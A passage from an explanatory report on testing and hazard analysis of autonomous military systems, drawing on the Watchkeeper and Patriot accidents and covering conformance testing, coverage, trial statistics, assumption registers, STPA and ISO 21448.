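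A note in the requirements required the software to take the aircraft's altitude from a GPS-based reference. If the note applied to the search for a touchdown, using a laser reading to start that search would have been a bug. Elbit told the panel that the lasers were the intended reference for this step, and the panel accepted that the conditions had been met. The note probably applies to the separate rule for Master Override with faulty lasers, where the software needs another source of height.

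The software did have an acknowledged bug elsewhere, in which two of the override settings were swapped, but the panel did not list it among the causes of the crash. The panel also found that the lasers were working, and it did not blame the failed ground radar.

Human decisions also contributed. The panel considered the choice of Master Override premature, because the aircraft had plenty of fuel and the crew could have waited or asked for advice. If they had left it off, the time limit would have expired a third time and the aircraft would have flown around again. The officer who authorised the flight had no training specific to that role on Watchkeeper. The flying supervisor was not qualified on the aircraft and did not learn of the difficulties until it had crashed. The panel identified 11 contributory factors, including the decision to fly when low cloud was forecast.

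### Weather limits missing from the documents

A military aircraft's release to service is the document that authorises its use and states its limits. The captain checked Watchkeeper's release to service on the morning of the flight, and it contained no cloud or visibility limit for landing. The technical manual described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, and the crew's reference cards contained the procedure for landing in low cloud. The panel concluded that the crew had complied with all the weather rules reasonably available to them. It considered the decision to launch reasonable given those documents, but listed flying in that forecast as a contributory factor.

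Since 2013 Thales had restricted its own flights at West Wales Airport when there was cloud at the connect point, for reasons unrelated to the landing logic, but it had not told the Ministry of Defence's airworthiness authority or the Army crews at Boscombe Down. Commenting on the inquiry, the head of the Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the weather documents "woefully inadequate" and said the all-weather claim was untrue. He wrote that the landing system "appears to work as designed in good weather".

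Another Watchkeeper, WK031, had already crashed at West Wales Airport in October 2014 after its software registered a false touchdown. A gust of wind had produced the misleading acceleration, and fog or reflections from a wet runway had caused the lasers to give false readings. In February 2015 investigators issued safety advice about the software. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft treated the problem as one of capability, not safety, because it expected any repeat to end on the runway and thought similar weather unlikely. Thales proposed changes, including a physical switch on the wheels. The team then decided to wait for the WK031 inquiry to report, while Thales waited for further direction from the team.

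After the WK031 accident, people focused on whether similar weather would return. But a nose-down turn through cloud had the same effect on the software as a gust near the runway, so a list of known causes gave little protection. The panel recommended a review to find every circumstance in which the software could register a touchdown while the aircraft was in the air. The panel could not say whether there were other such circumstances because it never understood the software in enough detail.

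Testers could have exposed the assumption in a simulator by placing the aircraft at the connect point, 110 m up, setting both lasers to read half a metre, and letting the approach continue. They would have had to run the test with Master Override both on and off. With it off, the aircraft would have abandoned the landing, as WK006 did twice, and an inattentive tester might have recorded this as proof that the protection worked.

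### Patriot and friendly aircraft in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot concluded that a Patriot battery was targeting him and fired on its radar, but nobody was killed.

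According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew, and the Tornado's track met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft electronically and received no friendly reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence as their rules of engagement allowed.

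The rule depended on the assumption that no friendly aircraft would both fly like an anti-radiation missile and fail to reply. The criteria were broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than those that Iraq might have. Unlike the 1991 Patriot clock error, this was not a mistake in the program's arithmetic. The British board listed the criteria as a contributory factor, along with rules of engagement that were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft in this position.

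The board also thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had most probably developed a fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery could have used a second identification mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. The board criticised the battery's "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software had fired by itself.

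The board found that the training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on general threats than on false alarms. This made the crew less likely to question the system's classification of the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war. It judged Patriot's record against ballistic missiles a success, but criticised poor identification equipment, poor sharing of information between units, and largely automatic operation. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers had prepared for, but in Iraq the system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

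The original assumption was dangerous because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles. If the system misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false threats in 41,000 sorties, almost half the number of ballistic missiles it engaged. A test against incoming missiles alone would never reveal this. Testers would have had to fly large numbers of friendly aircraft along their normal routes, including some with their identification equipment switched off, and count how often Patriot classified one as a missile. They would also have had to test the crew with these false alarms, since the crew was supposed to catch them.

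### How far each case shows a conforming system failing

WK006 is the best-documented example, because the panel could compare the recorded behaviour with the written requirements. That evidence covers only the software. The Army had wanted an all-weather aircraft, and Watchkeeper as a whole did not meet that standard. The crew also used Master Override, so the landing logic alone did not cause the crash. Still, the software could treat an aircraft 325 ft up as having landed even if nobody broke a weather limit or misread an instrument.

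The first Global Hawk accident is the simplest. Nobody disputes that the termination code was valid or that the aircraft responded correctly, and the argument about Ryan's paperwork concerns only how the code reached the aircraft. The accident is weak evidence about complex autonomous behaviour, because a simple radio-controlled device with no autonomy could have obeyed the same signal, although an aircraft with a pilot might have survived it.

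The taxi accident supports the claim only if "the system" means the aircraft alone. The aircraft followed its plan, but the programme also produced that plan. A customer who bought the aircraft and the planning system together could reasonably call a 155-knot taxi command a bug. The missing validation also suggests that thorough ordinary checking might have caught the error.

Of the four cases, Patriot provides the weakest support. The British board's findings indicate that the classification software applied its criteria to the Tornado as written, but the aircraft probably failed to identify itself because of broken equipment, and people made the decision to fire. The F/A-18 shootdown adds less, since the task force's general criticisms do not establish that the software handled that aircraft's track correctly. Patriot still shows how a rule meant for one kind of war can become dangerous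 in another without any change to the code.

These four accidents do not show how common such accidents are. They attract attention because the software followed its instructions, while many other military accidents have involved ordinary bugs, worn parts or pilot error. They are also cases in which someone kept good enough records to tell whether the software had followed its instructions. If the Watchkeeper panel had not obtained the requirements, it could have established that the aircraft dived, but not whether the software was supposed to make it dive.

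## What conformance testing establishes

Conformance testers compare a system's behaviour with the written rules, one condition at a time, before the system enters service. The Watchkeeper panel made the same comparison after a crash. The army learns from a pass that the system followed each written rule in the conditions the testers tried. How much the army can infer about other conditions depends on how the testers chose their trials.

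### From a written rule to a recorded result

Engineers give each rule in the specification, usually called a requirement, an identifier and choose one of four ways to verify it. In a test, they run the system and measure what happens. In a demonstration, they operate it and watch, with little or no measurement. In an analysis, they use calculation or simulation. In an inspection, they examine the equipment or its documents, for example to confirm that the truck carries the range sensor the army ordered. They set a pass mark beforehand, and afterwards record the result and the software version that produced it.

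Suppose the army has added a third rule to the supply truck's specification, a speed limit of 10 m/s. The traceability table might then look like this:

| Identifier | Rule | Method | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRK-01 | Stop for any obstacle taller than 30 cm within 20 m | Test | Stops without contact in all 120 runs | Version 1.4 passed, runs 1–120 |
| TRK-02 | Halt and hold after 10 seconds without a radio link | Demonstration | Halts and stays put in 10 of 10 trials | Version 1.4 failed, moved off in trial 7 |
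| TRK-03 | Never command more than 10 m/s | Analysis | No state of the program commands a higher speed | Version 1.3 passed, version 1.4 not yet analysed |

If the army lowers the obstacle height to 20 cm, engineers can use the first row to find the 120 runs they have to reconsider. They can also trace each test back to a rule to find tests that don't correspond to any rule. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, calls for "measurable and testable requirements" that engineers can trace to mission-critical functions.

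A test's expected result has to come from the rule. If a tester reads the code to find out what the truck should do, the test will confirm whatever the code does, including its mistakes. The Department of War's *AI-Augmented Testing*, a guide for teams that use generative AI to write tests, warns against this "circular validation".

Deriving tests from the rule still requires careful reading. The guide gives the example of a requirement to process approved requests within 3 seconds and log a warning if processing takes more than 5 seconds. One of the AI-suggested tests counts a time between 3 and 5 seconds as a success, although that exceeds the 3-second limit. The department has a human reviewer approve or reject such suggestions.

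### Code that no test reaches

A traceability table is built from the specification, so it cannot list program behaviour that the specification leaves out. For flight software, engineers therefore add structural coverage analysis, in which a tool records which parts of the code ran during the requirement-based tests. DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for such software, requires the most rigorous analysis at Level A, its most critical level. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the analysis should either show that the tests are adequate or lead engineers to improve them.

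Coverage has several levels. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and decision coverage requires every yes-or-no decision to go both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of its software engineering handbook, suggests 100% coverage by all three measures for the agency's top class of software.

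Suppose the truck's code commands braking if an object is taller than 30 cm and closer than 20 m. The strictest grade then needs three cases: a 35 cm box at 10 m, a 25 cm box at 10 m, and a 35 cm box at 25 m. The obstacle rule gives an expected result only for the first. It doesn't forbid stopping for small or distant objects, so a truck that stopped for everything would conform. Someone has to ask the army what the truck should do in the other two cases before writing those tests.

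Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, explain why flight software needs two kinds of coverage. Checking that every requirement has a test will generally find functions that the programmers failed to build, while checking that every part of the code has run will generally find functions they built without a requirement. Chilenski and Kurtz did this research at Boeing for the FAA, under DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard.

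Suppose the truck's commercial chassis came with a routine that pulls over to the kerb if the engine overheats. The engine never overheats in the 120 runs, so the tool marks the routine as unexecuted. NASA lists four possible explanations for such code:

- It does something essential that nobody wrote down as a requirement.
- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code is left over and the software does not need it.
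- The code is meant for a different configuration of the product.

In the first two cases, the project can add the requirement or the test. In the others, it may leave the code alone, but the manager may want to make sure the code cannot run by accident. For the truck, an engineer would have to find out whether the army wants a hot vehicle to park at the roadside near the enemy.

This check would probably miss the hazard lights from the earlier example. They flash after every sudden halt, so every braking run executes their code and the tool marks it as covered, even though no test checks the lights. The check also misses the mine. Nobody wrote a rule or any code for mines, so the tool has nothing to mark as unexecuted, and the truck's software can reach 100% coverage. In their comparison of requirements, design and code, Chilenski and Kurtz label a function absent from all three "null".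 Coverage can therefore expose a missing requirement only where a programmer has implemented the behaviour anyway.

### What a series of clean trials supports

Suppose the truck fails to stop with probability p on each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

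(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the truck's failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a truck that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts. After 120 trials without a failure, this upper bound is 2.5%. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the 300-trial bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

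Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how the truck is used. If it meets 50 obstacles on each delivery and fails to stop for 1% of them, it will hit something on about 39% of deliveries. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 clean trials, which would take nearly seven months of continuous running at ten minutes each.

Contracts can state pass marks in the same terms. Moyer's MIT undergraduate thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Military Systems in a High Stakes Environment* (2010), gives the example of a drone engine that must run for an average of at least 100 hours between failures, tested to 95% confidence. The designers expect 103 hours, but before testing they can only place the average between 98 and 108, so they cannot yet claim that the engine meets the specification. Moyer adds that earlier experience affects how much testing a system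 needs. For example, a carmaker knows roughly how a retuned suspension will behave, but may know very little about the endurance of a new engine.

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use. The truck's 120 runs cover 12 combinations of distance and speed, ten times each. If distance and speed almost entirely determine the outcome, the nine repeats of each combination add little information, and the evidence is closer to that of 12 trials than 120. The bound for 12 trials without a failure is about 22%. In a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, 300 identical runs amount to one trial.

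Running more trials cannot make up for testing in the wrong conditions. If a tenth of the obstacles an autonomous truck meets in service are on wet clay, where it always slides into them, its failure rate in service is at least 10%. It could still pass 300 or 3,000 trials on a dry track.

Testers also depart from the conditions of use when they pick hard cases. The Department of Defense advises them to save expensive live tests for conditions where the outcome is in doubt, because a test with a predictable result provides little evidence. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but the proportion of failures in such tests is not the failure rate in service. An army that wants to find weak spots and estimate the failure rate needs two sets of trials, one chosen for difficulty and one sampled from expected use.

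### Combinations of conditions

Weather alone gives the truck far more combinations of conditions than anyone could run. Even seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, produce 128 combinations, more than the truck's 120 runs. The Department of Defense expects fast simulators to cover trillions of scenarios, but it also warns that methods with such broad coverage rely on simplification, which makes them less accurate.

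Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, gives up on trying every full combination. Testers instead choose runs so that, for any t factors, every combination of their settings occurs at least once. With t = 2, they cover every pair. Suppose the truck's testers want to vary four factors, each with three settings. There are 81 full combinations, but these nine runs contain every pair:

| Run | Surface | Light | Load | Speed |
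|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Empty | 3 m/s |
| 2 | Dry | Dusk | Half | 6 m/s |
| 3 | Dry | Night | Full | 10 m/s |
| 4 | Wet | Day | Half | 10 m/s |
| 5 | Wet | Dusk | Full | 3 m/s |
| 6 | Wet | Night | Empty | 6 m/s |
| 7 | Mud | Day | Full | 6 m/s |
| 8 | Mud | Dusk | Empty | 10 m/s |
| 9 | Mud | Night | Half | 3 m/s |

Run 7 will trigger any failure that occurs whenever the truck is fully loaded in mud. None of the nine runs will trigger a failure that occurs only when the truck is fully loaded in mud at 10 m/s, because run 7 is the only one with that load and terrain, and it is at 6 m/s. Covering every combination of three settings would take 27 runs. The reduction in runs grows with the number of factors. The ten weather factors with five settings each have nearly ten million combinations but only 1,125 pairs of settings. Each run covers 45 of those pairs, so the testers need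 at least 25 runs, and a few dozen are enough.

These plans work well when one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. They do not give a failure rate, because the runs are not a sample of normal use, and they can miss a fault that appears only some of the time. They also combine only the factors that somebody has listed. A pairwise plan for Watchkeeper would have tested cloud at the connect point together with Master Override if someone had listed that cloud as a factor. Even then, one run might not have exposed the fault, since on WK006's first approach the lasers gave false readings in cloud but the software did not register a touchdown.

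### The case for conformance testing

An army that has ordered a truck must eventually decide whether to accept it and pay. It can decide by testing the truck against a pass mark agreed in advance, whereas a search for unexpected behaviour would first need a rule for when to stop. The Department of War therefore uses developmental testing to substantiate that a contractor has achieved the technical performance its contract requires.

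Contractors need the same protection because they base their price on what the specification asks for. If the army could refuse payment because a tester disliked something the truck did, careful bidders would add the cost of unknown repairs to their price or decline to bid, and the contract might go to a bidder who had not thought about the risk.

Written tests also allow a fair comparison between suppliers. If one truck stops in 118 of 120 runs and a rival stops in 105 of the same 120, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A count of strange behaviours would be much less useful for comparison, because it depends on how long and how skilfully the testers examined each truck.

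The software keeps changing after the purchase. An update that stops the truck from braking for tall grass may also make it slower to recognise a box. Engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after each change. The Department of War wants automated testing with every code change, as far as is practical. Its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* also asks contractors and government testers to automate and share as much of their testing as they can. Tests can run unattended only if somebody has already written down the right answer. Discovery testing benefits too, because engineers can add an unexpected situation to the regression tests once the army has decided what the truck should have done.

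A surprise is also easier to recognise against a record of normal behaviour. Suppose the truck usually stops after 14 or 15 m when the box is 20 m away, but on one run it takes 19 m. Every run passes. A tester who has seen only the 19 m run has no reason to suspect a fault, but one with the full record will ask whether a brake is sticking or the software detected the box late.

Test records can determine whether a programme survives. Moyer compares two US Army projects of the 1970s and 1980s that faced heavy criticism, the M-1 tank and the DIVAD air-defence system. The M-1 programme could answer its critics with rigorous test results and succeeded, while DIVAD's managers had deliberately kept testing short and the programme was cancelled. Moyer attributes the different outcomes to testing but accepts that the projects differed in other major ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

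### How the specification steers the budget

Managers like to report the share of requirements the system has met. Suppose a truck has passed 190 of its 200 requirements, or 95%. If the manager persuades the army to delete the other ten as too vague to test, the score rises to 100% without any change to the truck.

Something similar happens when engineers drop autonomous behaviour from the requirements as untestable, as in the Department of Defense's robot-arm example. The dropped behaviour has no identifier and no row in the table, so nobody schedules runs for it and it can never show up as a failure. A system can therefore meet its requirements and still fail its mission. Obstacle height stays in the requirements because it is easy to measure. The ability to judge whether a man lying beside the road is asleep, wounded or waiting in ambush is likely to be dropped, although it may matter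 more to the unit waiting for its water.

Tight schedules and budgets make the effect worse. Moyer observes that military programmes often run late and over budget, and that cutting tests is an easy way to appease Congress. The cuts are likely to fall on tests that payment does not depend on. Neither Moyer nor the Department of Defense estimates how much testing shifts in this way.

Better requirements can reduce it. The Department of Defense recommends that requirements for autonomy state which decisions the machine must make, what it needs to know to make them, how to judge whether a decision was good, and in what conditions it must decide. For the truck, one decision might be whether to wait at a blocked road or go around, judged by the delay and the risk to the cargo. The behaviour would then have a row in the table, but only if somebody had foreseen the decision.

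### The 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software

The Department of War's September 2026 instruction also covers code that developers write with the help of AI, for which it changes reviewing and record-keeping more than testing. AI-generated code and automated tests must go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models they used to generate or test the software. Harper's report for the news site DefenseScoop, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026), notes that staff could be held responsible if things go wrong.

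The Department of War's existing instructions still govern developmental and operational testing. The department also sets requirements for software that contains AI, whoever wrote it. The software's owners must define measurable performance benchmarks, check the software against them before deployment and monitor them in use, so this too is testing against written criteria. For security, the instruction requires some searching beyond those criteria, as teams must attack their own software and feed it malformed inputs, but it adds no general duty to look for unspecified behaviour in the field.

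## Turning unwritten assumptions into test conditions

A test plan drawn from the written rules covers only the conditions in those rules. Engineers can widen the plan by listing the assumptions behind each rule and testing the doubtful ones. For example, the supply truck's rule to halt and hold after 10 seconds without a radio link rests on the assumption that a stationary truck is safe. Once that assumption is written down, a tester can identify places where a stationary truck would be unsafe and test the rule there.

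### An assumption register

An assumption register is a table of domain assumptions that a project keeps alongside its table of requirements. To start one, engineers can go through the specification and ask of each rule when the army would regret that the truck had obeyed it. Part of the truck's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Who relies on it | If it is false | How likely | Decision |
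|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halted truck is safe | Author of the link-loss rule | River carries off truck and cargo | Likely on routes with fords | Test |
| The truck can slow by at least 5 m/s every second | Author of the stopping-distance proof | Truck hits someone on wet clay | Certain in the rainy season | Restrict to dry roads, then test |
| The range sensor's window stays clean | Programmers of the obstacle rule | Truck misses obstacles | Possible in dust | Monitor |
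| Soldiers stand clear when the truck restarts | Author of the unloading drill | Truck crushes a soldier | Likely at night | Test the drill with the drive disconnected |
| The fuel gauge is accurate to 5% | Route planners | Somebody has to fetch the truck | Rare | Accept |

The project can use the second column to see whom to ask about an assumption and whom to warn if it turns out to be false. If Thales and the Army had shared a register, the Army could have learned from it about the cloud limit that Thales applied to its own Watchkeeper flights.

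If the project decides to test an assumption, the entry becomes a test condition. If it decides to monitor the assumption, software or people check during use whether it still holds. Restricting use keeps the truck away from places where the assumption is doubtful, but it adds a new assumption that soldiers under pressure will know the limit and obey it. If the project accepts a risk, someone with the authority to do so should sign the entry.

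Likelihood is the hardest column to fill in. Suppose the engineers see a 5% chance that dust will blind the sensor on summer convoys, at a cost of $2 million in wrecked trucks. If a test would reveal the problem four times out of five, and the repair is cheap, the test is worth about 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $80,000. A test costing $30,000 would be good value at that likelihood but not at 1%, where it would be worth only $16,000, and nobody has the data to tell 1% from 5% for a new vehicle. It is safer to rank entries by the harm they could do and use likelihood only to choose between entries of similar harm. After the first Watchkeeper crash, the Ministry of Defence team thought similar weather unlikely, and the second crash came about a year later.

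Official guidance covers parts of such a register. The Department of Defense gives one line to "documenting assumed operational constraints" in a list of good practices for writing requirements. It says more about assumptions that people make without noticing, by describing a task the way humans already do it. For example, if army drivers must rest for half an hour every four hours, someone may copy that stop into an autonomous truck's requirements, although the truck needs no rest and is an easy target when parked. The department also wants anyone who uses formal proof to document the assumptions carefully.

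Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It requires any AI model built for real use to come with the information people need to judge its risks, which should include its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Anyone reusing the model in another vehicle must first be satisfied that they have access to this information. If the truck's obstacle detector came from a mining lorry, for instance, the army would want to know whether its developers had assumed that everyone on the site wears a reflective jacket.

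### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The results of asking when the army would regret a rule depend on the skill of the person asking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that replaces this single question with a series of prompts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

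Older methods concentrate on things that break. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the events that could combine to cause it. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, illustrate why preventing failures is not enough. They describe a spacecraft whose software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, which is much the same mistake that Watchkeeper's software made.

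Analysts using STPA treat an accident as a failure of control. They ask which commands would be dangerous, and in what circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. The Department of Defense describes four steps in the analysis, which the truck's halt command can illustrate.

The analysts first list the possible losses of anything the stakeholders value. For the truck, these would include a death or injury, a wrecked truck, and a unit left without water. A failed mission counts as a loss, so the two-day delay that the written requirement allowed belongs on the list. The analysts then identify hazards, which are system states that could lead to a loss, and write a constraint for each one. One hazard is the truck standing where a river can reach it, and the constraint is that it must not stand there.

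In the second step, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The operator at base sends the truck its route and orders, and the driving software commands the engine and brakes. The software receives range readings, its position and the state of the radio link, and the operator receives video while the link lasts. Even a rough sketch shows that the software receives no information about water and that the soldiers unloading the truck have no link to anyone who could stop it from driving off.

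In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the halt command, they might write:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The link drops for nine seconds out of every ten, and the truck drives on for an hour |
| Given when it should not be | The software halts the truck in a ford |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software waits 10 seconds, during which a truck at 10 m/s covers 100 m with nobody able to stop it |
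| Too long or too short | The halt ends as soon as the link returns, while a soldier is in the cargo bed |

An analyst can identify the loophole, the ford and the soldier from one command and four prompts. However, the prompts do not mention rivers, so the analyst has to know or guess that the route crosses one.

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain what could lead to an unsafe command. In one scenario, every component works, but the high banks cut off the truck's radio signal as it drives down to the river. The software has no information about water, so it commands a halt after 10 seconds. The operator can tell from the map where the truck must be but cannot order it out without the radio link.

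### A test condition for the ford

The testers can write a test condition from this scenario. The ford they use is 40 m wide and only 20 cm deep, so they can recover the truck safely.

- Assumption under test: a halted truck is safe.
- Set-up: the truck carries half a load and drives through the ford at 3 m/s.
- Trigger: testers cut the radio link when the truck is 30 m short of the water, 10 m short of it, 5 m into it or 20 m into it. They restore the link after 9 seconds, 30 seconds or 5 minutes.
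- Expected result: the truck never stands still in the water.

This makes 12 runs, which take about two hours at ten minutes each. The expected result comes from the constraint the analysts wrote in the first step. The specification could not supply it, because the current truck is obeying the specification's link-loss rule when it halts in the river.

Because of the ten-second delay, the test result depends on where the truck is when the link is cut. On firm ground, the truck covers 30 m before the software reacts and another 2.4 m while it brakes, so it stops in the water only if the link fails between 32 m before the ford and 8 m into it. A tester who cut the link when the truck was in midstream would see it climb the far bank and stop about 12 m past the water, and might record a pass.

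The army can predict how the present software will behave without testing it at a river, so it would do better to change the rule first and use the 12 runs to test the new version. The new rule might have the truck drive on to the next stopping place marked on its route. That rule depends on its own assumptions, such as that the map is up to date and the stopping place is empty, and these go into the register too.

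A constraint can also set a limit for a runtime monitor. Hobbs et al. (2022) used STPA this way for a drone that a neural network flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. They derived safety constraints from accidents and hazards, and separate software then had to enforce those constraints by preventing collisions and keeping the drone inside a set area.

### The missile defence assessment

The US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA in the 2000s, when it was joining separately developed radars, command systems and interceptors into one Ballistic Missile Defense System. Each part had its own safety programme, but connecting them created new risks. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the agency assessed two configurations of the combined system. Pereira was the system's safety officer,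 Howard worked for the consultancy Safeware Engineering, and Lee was its president.

The analysts used worksheets to check every control action against the same four ways of being unsafe. Pereira and colleagues illustrate the work with a fictional interceptor system that resembles the real ones. Its main hazard is an accidental launch. The "fire enable" command prepares a launch station to accept orders for a live interceptor. Failing to send it may be a problem for the mission but doesn't cause an accidental launch. If someone sends it at the wrong moment, the station is one step closer to firing.

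According to the fictional specification, the fire control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters a "weapons free" command and the system has at least one active track, meaning a target it is following. The documents did not make clear when a track counted as active, so the analysts asked the developers and learned that operators can set tracks to expire after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed intercept. If an operator deselects all three options, no track ever expires, and an accidental "weapons free" would enable firing even with no threat in the sky.

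The designers assumed operators would leave at least one option selected. With a simulated interceptor connected, a tester could deselect all three options, let a target disappear, enter "weapons free" and see within minutes whether the launch station receives the command.

The second cause in the example involves testing. Crews periodically check the system with a simulator in place of the interceptor, and the launch station reports whether it is connected to a simulator or a live weapon. When someone switches the connection, the fire control computer receives the update after a short delay, during which a command meant for the simulator could reach a live launch station. No component fails in either case, and testing each component on its own would probably have found nothing wrong.

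The example illustrates the method well but is weak evidence of how much the method achieved. Pereira and colleagues report that the agency used the real results to decide which risks to accept and to plan fixes for others, but they do not give the number of problems found, the staff time involved or the changes that followed. They had not expected to discover new hazards so late in development and were mainly looking for new ways known hazards could arise.

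The "non-advocate" assessment was meant to be independent of the programmes it examined, but its authors were not independent of STPA. Leveson dedicates *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) to the engineers who taught her system safety, and singles out Grady Lee.

### Results from flight tests

In July 2023, a US Air Force team made the first test flight in which machine-learning software controlled a drone in the Pentagon's largest size class, an XQ-58A. Bowers and Thomas (2024) explain in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that the software had learned by trial and error, and that they applied STPA before the flight but after the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews.

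The Department of Defense reports that the analysis uncovered 50 further safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection for keeping the aircraft within its flight limits, some ambiguous procedures for handing control between human and software, and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre that was meant to make that handover safe. Checking each component separately could easily miss these problems.

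The 50 issues show that the earlier reviews missed a lot, but not that STPA was the best way to find them. A second conventional review by new experts might also have found many. The count doesn't measure how serious each issue was, and the 49 changes were to test procedures, so the figures are weak evidence of any improvement in the aircraft itself. Thomas is also a co-author of the STPA handbook.

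Engineers outside this circle have tried STPA on other uncrewed aircraft. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner compare it with Test Hazards Analysis, the traditional method in flight testing, on a remotely piloted aircraft at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, Stoll (2020) argues that older methods, designed for electromechanical systems, give too little guidance for software-heavy ones. Each of these studies concerns a single aircraft, so its results may depend as much on the analysts as on the method. A fair comparison would have several teams analyse the same system for the same number of hours, with half of them using each method.

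The Department of Defense warns that the quality of an STPA can vary widely with the analysts' skill and the involvement of people who know the domain. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, so a project still has to fill in the likelihood column of its register by other means.

### ISO 21448 and enemies who choose the conditions

SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality") is the car-industry standard that Daw and Holloway compare with Innocuity. It was published in 2022 as ISO 21448 and covers harm caused by gaps in a specification or by limits in performance, such as a camera that cannot see into low sun.

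ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. A lost radio link on a dry, empty road is a known safe scenario for the truck. The ford was an unknown unsafe scenario until an analyst thought of it, which made it a known unsafe one. Developers try to make known unsafe scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting its use. They also search for unknown unsafe scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown safe scenarios do no harm, but developers can't distinguish them from unknown unsafe ones until they find and assess them.

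The standard also describes triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances that set off a dangerous reaction in a system with a weakness. For Watchkeeper, cloud just below the connect point was a triggering condition, and the weakness was landing logic that accepted false laser readings. Recording both in the register helps because other conditions may expose the same weakness, as the two Watchkeeper crashes showed.

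On public roads, developers can estimate how often a triggering condition will occur. Suppose the truck's link fails at random twice on each three-hour trip, for a minute or more each time. The truck takes about 13 seconds to cross the ford, so a failure must begin within a window of about 13 seconds to leave it standing in the water. The chance of this on any one trip is roughly 2 × 13/10,800, or one in 400. An enemy with a jammer and a view of the river could make it happen on every trip.

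ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate misuse by the vehicle's users. An enemy who jams the radio at the ford does not fit neatly into either category, and one who leaves a 35 cm cardboard box in the road fits even less well. The truck will stop for the box as it did in its 120 test runs, and the enemy can then ambush it. Because the box counts as a known safe scenario, the army has no reason under the standard's method to look at it again.

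For hostile conditions, the register should therefore record what an enemy would have to know, own and risk to make the assumption false, rather than how likely the condition is. A cardboard box costs almost nothing, and anyone who has watched the truck for a day knows that a box will work. Flooding a road takes far more effort. The test plan should put the easiest attacks first, even if the same conditions would almost never arise by chance.

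*White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, describes the behaviour of an AI component under adversarial attack as a core challenge and finds no settled answer in classical safety engineering. The Ministry of Defence still requires its teams to test for it. When they buy a civilian robotic or autonomous system that contains AI, they must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use. They must then test how far performance drops, with particular attention to hostile action. If the truck's driving software was designed for a warehouse, the delta might include mud, smoke, craters and deliberate attempts to make the truck crash.

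### The operating envelope as a planning tool

An operating envelope gives testers a list of factors to vary and a limit for each. They can choose one value well inside the limit, one at it and one beyond it. For the truck, part of the plan might be:

| Condition | Inside | At the limit | Outside | Who or what enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of water | 5 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | Route planner |
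| Slope | 4° | 10° | 13° | Tilt sensor |
| Light | Noon | Dusk | Night | Operator |

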